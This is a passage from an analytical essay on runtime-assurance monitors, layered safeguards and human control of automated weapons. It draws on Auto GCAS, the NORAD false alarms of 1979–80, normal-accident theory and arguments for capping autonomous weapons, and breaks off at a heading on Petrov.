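Auto GCAS is a runtime assurance system in which the pilot is the main controller. It uses the aircraft's position and speed, a model of how the aircraft flies and a digital terrain map to keep predicting the path the jet would follow if a recovery began at that moment. The recovery is always a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull. The prediction shows whether the aircraft can still pull out, which is a better test of danger than the direction of the dive, since any diving aircraft is heading for the ground.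 According to an account from Edwards AFB, the Air Force's test base in California, the autopilot begins the recovery at the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile.

The designers also had to decide how close to the ground an aircraft could come before the system stepped in. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds, in which an aircraft at 400 knots covers about 310 metres. An alert pilot would already have pulled up with less time than that to spare, so the system does not take over from someone who was about to act.

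Preventing collisions was only the third priority. Hobbs and colleagues list the requirements in this order:

| Priority | Examples |
|---|---|
| Do no harm | Stay inactive during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a supporting subsystem has failed; let the pilot interrupt a recovery |
| Do not interfere | Stay inactive during landing; let the pilot turn the system off or choose smaller safety margins |
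| Prevent collisions | Recover when the predicted path meets the terrain plus a buffer; stop as soon as the aircraft will clear it |

The order makes sense because a monitor that can fly the aircraft can also crash it. If the navigation unit failed and the computer had up and down reversed, Auto GCAS could roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. To keep one failed part from causing such an accident, the system runs hardware and software tests, called System Wide Integrity Management, on the equipment it relies on. The order also mattered for pilots' acceptance, because they can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single needless recovery would probably lead them to do so.

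The latest official count is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved by the system since September 2014, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page. Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The head of its Israeli subsidiary repeated those figures when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, as JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’*, which relays an Air Force Safety Center account of a 2020 rescue over Alaska, adds three F-22s to the 12 F-16s.

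This is good evidence that a monitor with the power to take over can save lives. The system is meant to stop pilots flying undamaged aircraft into the ground, which accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. However, a count of rescues leaves out any crashes that the system failed to prevent and any unnecessary recoveries, so it does not give a success rate. The laboratory's statement that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes is a developer's estimate.

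The flight tests give a better idea of reliability. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, this shows only that the system fails less than about once in 560 recoveries, if the tests resembled real emergencies. That is far from one in a billion, but a last resort does not have to be that reliable. If a pilot needed rescuing once in 100,000 flight hours and the rescue failed once in 560 times, a crash of this kind would happen about once in 56 million hours.

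Taiwan's experience shows that a monitor can be hard to add later. Its older F-16s have analogue flight controls, which Auto GCAS cannot command directly. Legislators approved money for the system in 2018. In January 2026, after another F-16 had crashed into the sea, the defence minister promised to finish installing it by the end of 2027. A former instructor quoted by NOWnews warned against blaming that crash on the missing system, because Auto GCAS takes its data from the mission computer and cannot act if that computer has failed.

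### Checks on the monitor itself

A heartbeat check is the simplest way to detect that a component has stopped working. Each component sends a short signal at regular intervals, and the monitor treats a component as failed if its signal stops. A reasonableness check tests whether incoming data fall within a plausible range. For example, an altitude reading that drops 5,000 feet in a tenth of a second must be wrong.

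Both checks are easy to run, but they miss errors that look normal. The Patriot computer at Dhahran would have passed both, because it was still running and its clock, though slow, gave plausible times.

Hobbs and colleagues describe designs in which several monitors look for different problems. A failure monitor checks for sensor data that are wrong or out of date. An interlock monitor checks for conditions in which the backup's manoeuvre would itself be dangerous. One of their examples is a robot physically connected to another machine, as the Navy's drone boat was to its towboat.

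When Auto GCAS fails its own checks, it stops intervening, which makes sense because a trained pilot is normally flying the aircraft. An automatic gun may have nobody in that role, so its designers would have to choose whether a monitor that fails its checks should stop the gun or leave it running unsupervised.

In 2017 ASTM International, a standards organisation, published a standard for this kind of design in unmanned aircraft, F3269, which is based on Simplex. Manufacturers must put most of their effort into checking the monitor, the decision logic and the backup, and in return they can use a main controller that they could not have certified alone. The standard also covers aircraft with several backups, such as separate ones for avoiding other aircraft, avoiding the ground and staying out of no-fly zones. A second edition allowed for designs that adjust commands instead of switching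 controllers.

Several backups can conflict. For example, an aircraft about to hit both the ground and the edge of a no-fly zone may have to enter the zone to climb. One solution is to build a single system that looks for a manoeuvre that satisfies every limit. The Air Force's combined system for avoiding the ground and other aircraft works like this, but Hobbs and colleagues note that this integration adds a lot of cost and time. Separate modules are easier to check and replace, but something then has to decide which danger takes priority. F3269 helps with that problem for flight, but it does not deal with the decision to fire a weapon.

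### An experiment with faulty orders

A monitor enforces only the limits its designers gave it. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested what happens when a vehicle drives safely but follows bad orders. They simulated a car that had to pass certain checkpoints, keep out of restricted areas and reach its goal before its fuel budget ran out. Then they corrupted the orders from its planner, so that it might skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or waste too much of its budget. They ran six versions of the system 108 times each, with the same traffic, routes and faults:

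| Monitor | Missions completed | Runs that entered a restricted area | Average interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 31% | 0 |
| Checks the mission's current state | 44% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Predicts driving safety | 48% | 31% | 2.8 |
| Open-source collision avoidance | 40% | 41% | 49.6 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Predicts driving safety and the mission | 73% | 15% | 5.4 |

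The Simplex monitor worked as designed but made no difference to the missions, because it was built to prevent crashes, not skipped checkpoints. The monitor that checked the mission's current state against the rules detected a problem in 41 per cent of runs. Even so, runs with this monitor completed no more missions than runs without one, because it often intervened too late to save the mission. This is the same timing problem as in braking, but with fuel and checkpoints instead of distance and speed.

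The monitor that looked ahead did much better, but more than a quarter of its missions still failed. Tsai and Hariri also designed the monitor and the faults, so the test favours their approach. A kind of fault they had not thought of might have passed through all six versions.

The planner in those runs followed fixed rules. Tsai and Hariri also tried a learned controller, a neural network already trained to drive on simulated highways, without further training. They translated its choices, such as "faster" or "lane left", into the same kind of orders and left the monitor unchanged. On its own, the network did not cope with the faults either. That part of the study had only 36 runs per method, so the margin of error is roughly 16 percentage points. It still shows that engineers can put a different controller under the same monitor without rebuilding the monitor, as supporters of Simplex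 claim.

### What several layers add

Suppose that three monitors each miss one fault in ten, and that whether one misses a fault has no bearing on whether the others do. Of 1,000 faults, the first monitor lets 100 through. The second misses 10 of those, and the third misses one. Together they miss 1 in 1,000:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Layers also make testing easier. Engineers need about 30 test faults to show with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor misses no more than one fault in ten, provided it catches all of them. They need about 3,000 to show in the same way that a single monitor misses no more than one in 1,000. Three of the weaker monitors would together reach one in 1,000 if they missed faults independently, so they may be much easier to build and check than one excellent monitor. This calculation fails if the layers have a common-cause failure, so engineers also need to test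 whether they miss the same faults.

One way to make layers differ is to give each a different job. Hobbs and colleagues describe a drone with four levels of control, each with its own monitor and backup. The lowest monitor keeps the drone stable, the next checks its steering commands, the third checks that the points on its route are safe, and the highest checks the tasks the drone has accepted. An order to fly into a mountain might get past the lowest monitor, but the route monitor should catch it.

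High-reliability theorists came to a similar view by studying organisations. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, began observing air traffic control, an electricity grid and US Navy aircraft carriers. All three ran dangerous and complicated operations with remarkably few serious accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), a study of carriers, they attribute much of this safety record to overlap. Several people follow each landing and keep checking with one another over separate channels, and even the most junior sailor on deck who sees a danger can suspend flying. Crews also train constantly, partly because so many members are new.

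On this view, backups and cross-checks can make a hazardous system more reliable than any of its parts, as long as the organisation works hard at it. But the Berkeley group chose organisations that were already doing well, so their research cannot show that the same habits would have saved one that was doing badly. The layers on an aircraft carrier are also mostly people, who can notice dangers nobody had listed. The theory therefore supports adding monitoring machines to a well-trained crew more than it supports replacing the crew with them.

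### Whether "lawful target" can be written as a limit

Proponents accept that runtime assurance needs a limit that engineers can write down and sensors can measure. Engineers express each limit as a quantity that must not fall below zero. For two aircraft that must stay 30 metres apart, the quantity is the distance between them minus 30 metres. For Auto GCAS, it is in effect the height of the predicted recovery path above the terrain, minus a buffer. The ground is easy to define, and an accurate map shows where it is.

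The law of war has no such quantity. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), an object is a lawful target if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An attack is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to that advantage. A soldier who has surrendered, or is too badly wounded to fight, is not a lawful target.

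Location is easy to measure, and software can often recognise a tank. But whether a warehouse is used to store ammunition depends on what people are doing inside it, and its purpose depends on what they intend to do next. No sensor measures whether harm is excessive. Engineers could train a neural network as the monitor, to estimate whether a target is lawful. But the argument for Simplex depends on the monitor being simple, and the network would be a second complex machine that nobody can fully check.

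Missile defence is a much easier case. An object that meets Phalanx's preset conditions for course and speed is very likely to be a weapon, and a ship may lawfully shoot down a weapon coming towards it. So a few measurements can largely replace a legal judgement. They are less reliable for aircraft, since an airliner and a bomber can fly the same course.

Commanders can also set limits that rule out some shots without defining every lawful one. A monitor could block any shot into a protected area, any shot at an aircraft that has correctly answered a friend-or-foe query, and any launch beyond a fixed number of missiles. But even enforcing a boundary on a map requires accurate position data. *The Assurance Monitor Pattern* (Duracz, Chandy and colleagues, 2020) describes a monitor that keeps a drone out of no-fly zones and can replace a learned controller with a safe one. The drone works out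 its position partly by matching photographs of the ground, and a picture of cloud-covered water could match many places. The monitor therefore estimates the probability of entering a forbidden zone. If the estimate is too uncertain, the monitor can request more data, such as a satellite fix, or order a change of course.

A missile has to change course while its flight can still be aborted. The last moment when that is possible is the edge of the safe set, and after it even a perfect monitor can do nothing.

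Limits of this kind can show that a shot is wrong, but a shot that breaks none of them may still be unlawful. They could still have helped in some of the worst cases. The crew of the USS *Vincennes* believed the airliner was descending, while Aegis showed it climbing. A system that monitored the crew, as Auto GCAS monitors a pilot, could have detected the mismatch and held the missile until an officer had checked again. The rule would have been short enough to check thoroughly and could have been applied without deciding whether the aircraft was a lawful target, but someone would have had to anticipate the need for it before the shootdown in 1988.

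## The view that added layers bring accidents of their own

Critics of layered monitoring accept that a monitor can catch errors, but argue that in certain systems the errors it introduces can outweigh the ones it catches. The sociologist Charles Perrow made the best-known version of this argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

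### Accidents that come from the design as a whole

At Three Mile Island a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. A light on the control panel served as a simple monitor of the valve, and when it went out the operators thought the valve had closed. But the light only showed whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open, and for more than two hours nobody realised that water was still escaping. Emergency pumps started automatically, as they should have, but the operators cut them back because another instrument seemed to show that the system held too much water.

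Perrow attributed such accidents to tight coupling in combination with interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see at the time. He sorted whole industries by these two properties:

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Simple interactions | Most factories | Dams |
| Complex interactions | Universities | Nuclear power plants |

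Perrow called an accident "normal" if it comes from the way a system's parts fit together, so that care alone cannot rule it out. Such accidents need not be common. Tightly coupled systems need central control and strict procedures because nobody has time to improvise, but complex systems need people on the spot who can depart from the procedure when something unexpected happens. Perrow doubted that any organisation could manage both, while high-reliability theorists reply that aircraft carrier crews do.

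An automated air defence has very little slack, so it belongs in the right-hand column. Whether it belongs in the bottom row depends on how its parts are connected, and every monitor adds connections. Ten parts can interact in 45 pairs, and adding three monitors raises that to 78. Good design blocks most of these interactions, but one that nobody thought of may remain. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added late as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

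### How a backup can backfire

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, applied Perrow's theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In a 2004 article about guards at nuclear sites, he described three ways redundancy can make a system less safe.

A backup can introduce a new cause of failure that defeats all the other safeguards. An extra guard at a nuclear site might stop a thief, but might also be a thief with inside knowledge of the other guards. Similarly, if a software monitor has the authority to shut down every battery in a network, a fault in that monitor could disarm them all at once.

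People may also check less carefully when they know someone else is checking, which Sagan called social shirking. Two officers who each expect the other to examine a track may both only glance at it. Automating the checks may not remove the problem, because the people who write the software can shirk too. A team that knows a monitor will catch unsafe commands has less reason to look for the fault that produces them.

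Finally, a safeguard can encourage people to take greater risks, which Sagan called overcompensation. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather might stop the rubber rings in its boosters from sealing. In its final recommendation to launch, the manufacturer argued that if the primary ring did not seat, the secondary one would. Both failed, and seven people died. Runtime assurance creates a similar temptation, because one of its selling points is that a manufacturer can use a controller it could not have certified without a monitor. The riskier controller then offsets some of the safety that the monitor adds.

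Sagan's argument includes no estimate of how large any of these effects is. A backup that makes people somewhat careless may still prevent far more accidents than the carelessness causes.

### When every part works as specified

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is concerned with accidents in which no component fails. Her paper *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during descent, their sensors produced a brief spurious signal, which was normal and expected. The software engineers had been told that such a signal would mean the lander had touched down, so the software interpreted it that way and shut off the engines. The lander crashed, although both the legs and the software had met their requirements.

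In Leveson's other example, a Navy pilot followed instructions to aim at the aircraft in front of him and fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody involved knew that his aircraft's software could substitute a different missile if the chosen one was in a poor position. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software launched a live missile instead.

A second computer built to the same requirements would not have saved the lander, because it would have received the same signal from the legs and also commanded the engines to stop. A monitor with a different requirement might have helped, for example one that kept the engines running while the estimated height was more than a few metres. But someone would first have had to recognise that the original requirement was incomplete, and they could then have corrected it.

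Leveson also objects to treating software failures as chance events. A program does the same thing whenever it runs under the same conditions, so multiplying one monitor's failure rate by another's may give a meaningless number. Defenders can reply that the conditions themselves vary by chance. That reply is reasonable for a machine whose use is well understood, but less so for a weapon that may face conditions nobody has recorded.

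Leveson does not oppose monitors. She wants engineers to identify and enforce the limits that the whole system must stay within, by means that include redundancy, interlocks and barriers. She also attributes the safety record of nuclear bombs to simple mechanical devices and a deliberate avoidance of software. Engineers who support runtime assurance have a similar preference for simple safeguards.

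### The NORAD alarms

In 1979 and 1980, equipment for testing and checking the American missile warning system produced three false reports of a Soviet attack. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes a system that already had several layers. Satellites could detect the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars could detect the missile itself. Because they measured different things, one could check the other.

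The satellites and Pave Paws, a radar that watched for missiles from submarines, sent their data directly to four command posts: NORAD in Colorado, Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate centre in Maryland. All other sensors reported only to NORAD, which analysed the data and sent the results to the other three.

People added further layers of review. Duty officers discussed doubtful signals in a missile display conference. In 1979 they held 78 of these about possible threats to North America, in addition to 1,544 routine ones. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, senior officers joined a threat assessment conference. The president would take part only in a missile attack conference, and none had ever been held.

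On 9 November 1979 a simulated mass attack, intended for testing, appeared on NORAD's live display, showing more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident in a memorandum to President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded within the White House in *NORAD False Alarm*. The staff could not immediately tell that the attack was simulated, and the system automatically passed the warning to other command centres. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. They judged the alarm false in less than six minutes, according to Brown, or in eight, according to an Air Force history page, *November 9, 1979*.

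Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, along with the president's airborne command post, which left without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The official investigation did not confirm newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape. After four months of tests, Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote to the head of the Air Force that the exact failure "could not be replicated". He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

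The alarm of 3 June 1980 began with a check on the communication lines. NORAD continuously sent filler messages to the other command posts so that they could see that the lines were working. Each message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. Then a chip costing 46 cents failed in the equipment that assembled the messages, and some of the zeros became twos. Hart and Goldwater describe what followed:

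1. At 2:26 a.m. SAC's display showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more.
2. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC nevertheless sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
3. The display cleared. It then showed missiles launched from the Soviet Union, and the Pentagon's display began to show submarine missiles.
4. Officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.
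5. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under the procedure for such a conference, the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

The last step is a small but clear example of tight coupling, because a meeting meant to end the alarm led to another aircraft taking off.

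NORAD then ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. On 6 June the false data appeared again, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. A White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), notes that this time officers contained the alarm without calling a threat assessment conference.

### Why both sides claim the same alarms

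Perrow's followers argue that the checks themselves caused the alarms. Test data set off the 1979 alarm, a line check set off the one on 3 June 1980, and an attempt to diagnose the line check set off another three days later. NORAD also could not see what it was sending to the other command posts, so SAC saw missiles on its screen that NORAD had never reported.

Supporters of added layers can point out that the sensors contradicted the false warnings, people then compared the two, and nobody launched a weapon. Brown told Carter that the system had corrected its errors before they could cascade dangerously. Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly", because people had correctly judged the false data.

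GAO, Congress's audit agency, was less reassured. Its 1981 report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, states that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis, and in 1985 GAO testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the senators were asking how close the country had come to nuclear war, which required many more decisions by senior people. GAO was also concerned about reactions short of war, such as starting bomber engines, which a Soviet observer might have taken for preparation to attack. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter about the danger of such errors, according to the National Security Archive.

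The cross-check was also weaker for missiles launched from the Soviet Union. Other command posts could compare NORAD's report of submarine missiles with direct data from satellites and the Pave Paws radars. For launches from Soviet territory, they had direct data only from the satellites, because the radars that would confirm the launch reported to NORAD alone. If the same fault had appeared while a satellite was mistaking something for a launch, the officers would have had less evidence for judging whether the warning was real.

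NORAD's repairs both removed connections and added layers. It changed the line check to a plain test message with no field for the number of missiles, so that a similar fault could no longer look like an attack. It also moved software testing to a separate site, at a cost of $16 million. Perrow would recognise both changes as ways to remove an unwanted connection. The added layers included programs that checked that each outgoing message matched the original data, and a display that showed NORAD's staff what they were sending. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warnings with the direct data before alerting the bombers.

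### Ding's third explanation

Perrow's theory and high-reliability theory both concentrate on systems already in service. In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the analysis should start earlier. He traces software accidents to decisions that contractors and procurement officials made years before.

Military software has usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which officials set the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and users test it near the end. By then, changing the basic design is expensive. Ding argues that this process raises the risk of accidents in three ways. It produces displays and controls that people struggle to use under stress. It leaves developers unaware of how crews will use the system in the field. And when users find a danger, the contractor often can't fix it without reworking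 the whole design.

Ding used process tracing, which means reconstructing the chain of decisions in a case and comparing it with what each theory would predict. He drew on declassified documents, interviews with contractors and officials, and an online archive of discussions about computer risks. He chose accidents that other writers had used to illustrate the two older theories, and added a case in which developers had worked closely with users:

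| Case | What happened | What Ding traces it to |
|---|---|---|
| USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | The crew thought a climbing airliner was descending | The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending |
| Patriot, 2003 | Three friendly-fire incidents occurred in a war with 12 Patriot engagements | Officials knew from exercises that friend-or-foe identification was poor, but did not get it fixed |
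| USS *John S. McCain*, 2017 | The destroyer turned into the path of a tanker and ten sailors died | The Navy modernised the steering system without consulting its own experts on usability |
| Kabul airlift, 2021 | Flight-planning software faltered as flights multiplied, and engineers repaired it within 12 hours | The developers had built it in short cycles with feedback from users |

Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier versions of the system, argued in the 1970s for an indicator that would show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. He did not get it, so the crew of the *Vincennes* had to compare readings taken at different times and do the subtraction themselves during a battle. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the written requirements in one meeting of a few hours. The 153-page official investigation of the shootdown does not mention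 RCA.

Two of the cases also support Perrow. When several Patriot radars near one another followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false missile track, and one such track led to the loss of the F-18. Overlapping radars are a form of redundancy, and the overlap produced the error. On the *McCain*, the captain was used to running the steering system in its backup mode, partly because he did not understand some of the automatic functions. That mode removed built-in safeguards and let crew at different stations take control of the steering. The ship also had alarms, but the crew ignored them because the display was too crowded to read.

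Ding accepts that each accident had several causes. He argues that procurement often explains why a system became so complicated, or why its crew could not run it safely, so his theory partly explains the conditions that the other two theories start from. His theory also applies to monitors, which contractors build and armed forces buy in the same way as the systems they monitor. A crew that first sees a monitor's alarms in the final tests may find them as unhelpful as those on the *McCain*.

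The evidence is suggestive but limited. Almost all major American military software of the period was built using some version of the waterfall process, so most accidents would involve waterfall software whether or not the process caused them. A stronger test would compare accident rates between waterfall systems and systems built another way. The Kabul case is a start, but it covers only flight-scheduling software used in a single 17-day operation, and Ding acknowledges that it can't establish safety over years of use.

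The NORAD alarms give Ding's theory mixed support. GAO looked for a link between the alarms and the way the government bought NORAD's computers, and found none. It blamed faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages. But GAO was mainly examining purchasing rules, while Ding asks whether developers listen to users. On that point, GAO found that the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had made NORAD use standard computers over its protests, though it connected this decision with delays and poor capacity, not the false alarms.

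Leveson and Ding also disagree about the remedy. Ding recommends "agile" development, in which programmers build a system in short cycles and revise it as users respond. Leveson considers this unacceptable for safety-critical software if it means starting to build before anyone has worked out the requirements. Ding concedes, however, that continuous revision may not suit nuclear command and control. A project could consult users early and repeatedly while settling its safety requirements before construction, which would have been enough in the case of Jaffe's indicator.

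### The engineers' reply

Engineers who favour monitors answer Perrow that a simple monitor need not add much complexity. That is a good answer to the claim that every layer makes a system harder to understand, but the 1980 alarm shows that simplicity is not enough. The line check was a row of zeros, about as simple as a check can be, but it used the same message format as a real warning, and one bad chip turned it into a false one. A monitor needs to be both simple and unable to produce a dangerous output when it fails, as NORAD's new test message was.

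They can also argue that one layer will often catch another's mistakes. Suppose that a machine without monitors would cause 1,000 accidents in a million missions. Each monitor stops 90 per cent of the accidents that reach it, independently of the others, but starts 50 new ones. These numbers are invented, but they show what the dispute turns on:

| Monitors | Accidents if monitors cannot stop those that other monitors start | Accidents if each can stop 90% of them |
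|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 110 | 20 |
| 3 | 151 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 200 | 0.3 |

If monitors cannot catch one another's mistakes, two is the best number, and adding a third returns the total risk to its level with one. Each additional monitor reduces the risk if they can catch those mistakes. The NORAD alarms support the engineers' view on this point, because direct sensor data exposed errors that the checking equipment had created. But the data helped only because they reached SAC by a route that bypassed NORAD's faulty equipment.

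### What evidence could decide it

Perrow's theory predicts that a complex and tightly coupled system will keep failing in unexpected ways even after engineers fix each earlier failure, and that some failures will start in the safety equipment. NORAD's later history fits this reasonably well. In 1985 GAO reported that NORAD had addressed the causes of the earlier alarms but that "the false events have not stopped". The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, cited by the National Security Archive, says that warning system failures continued after 1980 but did not trigger alert measures. His account also fits the engineers' view that faults will continue but layers will contain them.

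A long record from many comparable systems would be much better evidence. Perrow's view would be weaker if systems with more layers had fewer accidents for the same amount of use, including accidents the layers caused. It would also be weaker if most accidents came from known faults that nobody had repaired, as Ding argues for much of the Patriot's record. But researchers would have to classify the systems as complex or simple beforehand. Otherwise a supporter of Perrow could dismiss any safe system by saying it was not complex or had not run for long enough.

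A few near misses cannot provide such a record. Three false alarms without a disaster are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a chance of disaster as high as 63 per cent per alarm. There were 147 display conferences about possible threats between January 1979 and June 1980. Counting them all lowers the limit to about 2 per cent, but only if each was an equally severe test, and most were surely much milder. Even a 2 per cent chance per conference would be intolerable for a system that had nearly 100 of them a year.

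The alarms also came at times when nobody expected a war. Sagan argues that officers might have reacted more strongly in a crisis, or if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same moment. The officers had some time to think, because a missile from the Soviet Union took about 30 minutes to arrive. On 3 June SAC could call NORAD and ask whether the attack was real. A tank's active protection system has to respond in a fraction of a second, so its crew would have no time to make such a call.

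## The view that people must keep control and automation must be limited

Advocates of human control assume that some failures will get past every monitor, so they focus on how much damage a failed weapon can do before a person stops it. Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls this the weapon's damage potential in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under a person's control, but he worries that when it does fail, it may keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

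Scharre also doubts that engineers can find every fault beforehand. He reports that rigorous testing has in some cases cut software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at the lower rate its software would contain 2,000 errors. NASA did eliminate errors from the space shuttle's code, but that code had only about 500,000 lines, and Scharre thinks the same laborious process would be unworkable for millions.

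### Damage before anyone can step in

Damage potential depends on the weapon's power, how many missiles it carries, how fast it fires, how far it can travel, and how long a person takes to notice and correct a failure. Scharre illustrates this with four weapons that attack enemy radars, two real and two hypothetical. He supposes that all four have the same sensor and the same fault, which makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

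| Weapon | Who chooses the target | Time in the air | Wrong targets it can hit before a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | A person | About 4.5 minutes | One |
| Harpy, a drone that destroys itself when it strikes | The weapon | More than 2.5 hours | One |
| Drone that asks for approval (hypothetical) | A person | Hours | One, after which the operator can refuse further shots |
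| Fully autonomous drone (hypothetical) | The weapon | 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

The Harpy is more dangerous than the HARM because it searches a wide area for much longer, so it is more likely to come across a wrong target. Its operators may also be unable to recall it. But it can make only one mistake, whereas the fully autonomous drone can repeat the same mistake with every missile on board.

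Identical weapons share flaws, so Scharre wants commanders to add up the potential damage from every weapon of a given type in operation. Soldiers make mistakes too, but he thinks thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make the same one in the same way.

He also distinguishes weapons that can return to base from weapons that cannot. Launching a Harpy, which cannot return, is already a decision to use force. An armed drone can patrol and return, so a commander might send one out during a crisis without intending to attack anybody. If its software then identified something as a target, the drone could fire the first shot of a war.

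### Why a person at the controls may not be enough

In its 2016 paper on accidents, UNIDIR is less confident about people than Scharre is. At the time, diplomats were mainly asking who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon attacked unlawfully. UNIDIR replies that deciding who is responsible does not prevent accidents. Even if an officer is responsible for every shot, the weapon may hit the wrong target because the scene changed after launch.

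UNIDIR also doubts that teams of people and machines can prevent accidents on their own. Aerospace research has found that more automation sometimes increases operators' workload and leaves them less aware of what the machine is doing. If the same is true of weapons, an army still needs to limit what a weapon can do even when a person supervises it.

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 for what a supervisor should have. States have never agreed on a definition. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, divide the concept into three elements: the technology, the conditions in which a force uses the weapon, and the interaction between the operator and the machine. They regard the interaction as decisive because it concerns the moment when someone uses the weapon, and decisions that designers made years earlier cannot replace it.

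### The limits on offer

Scharre thinks armed forces could already use some autonomous weapons lawfully if they limited tightly enough when and where the weapons operate, for example under the sea, where there are no civilians. His account of tight coupling also supports putting breaks between linked systems.

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaigners, wants to ban weapons that target people and weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

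These proposals amount to six kinds of limit, shown here with invented examples:

| Limit | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A drone breaks off its attack at the edge of a marked zone | A civilian lorry inside the zone resembles a target |
| Time | A loitering weapon disarms itself after 20 minutes | It makes its mistake in the first minute |
| Type of target | A weapon may attack radars but not people | A friendly radar resembles an enemy one |
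| Number of engagements | A battery stops after two shots until an officer allows more | Both shots hit the wrong aircraft |
| Break between linked systems | A track from another battery cannot lead to a shot until someone accepts it | A tired operator accepts it without checking |
| Ban on a use | No force may deploy weapons that target people | An opponent ignores the ban |

None of these limits requires a machine to detect an error, which a monitor must do before it can act. A time limit, for example, ends the attack whether or not anyone has noticed a problem.

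### What a cap does when every monitor has failed

Suppose a drone boat carries 12 missiles and can fire one every ten seconds. A fault makes it treat fishing boats as enemy vessels, and every monitor misses the fault. A supervisor takes three minutes to realise what is happening. That is long enough for 18 shots, so the boat fires all 12 missiles. With a cap of two shots, it fires two. The difference grows if 20 boats have the same fault:

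| Arrangement | Wrong shots by one boat | Wrong shots by 20 boats |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, supervisor needs three minutes | 12 | 240 |
| No cap, supervisor needs 25 seconds | 3 | 60 |
| Cap of two shots per boat | 2 | 40 |
| Cap of two shots, and only five boats armed | 2 | 10 |

Monitors make a run of wrong shots less likely, and a cap on shots per mission limits its length. The average number of wrong shots per mission is at most the cap multiplied by the chance that every monitor fails. Engineers know the cap exactly because they set it, but they may be badly mistaken about the chance of failure, particularly if the monitors share a weakness.

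The cap on shots has to work independently of the software that chooses targets, because otherwise one fault could corrupt both the targeting and the count. The surest method is to load only two missiles. The Harpy is limited in the same way, since it carries a single warhead. A separate counter could instead cut the firing circuit, but it adds another device that can fail.

Even two mistaken shots can be a catastrophe. The USS *Vincennes* fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, so a cap of two shots would not have saved the passengers. A cap also would not prevent a flash war, which a single mistaken shot can start.

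### Petrov's judgement in 1983

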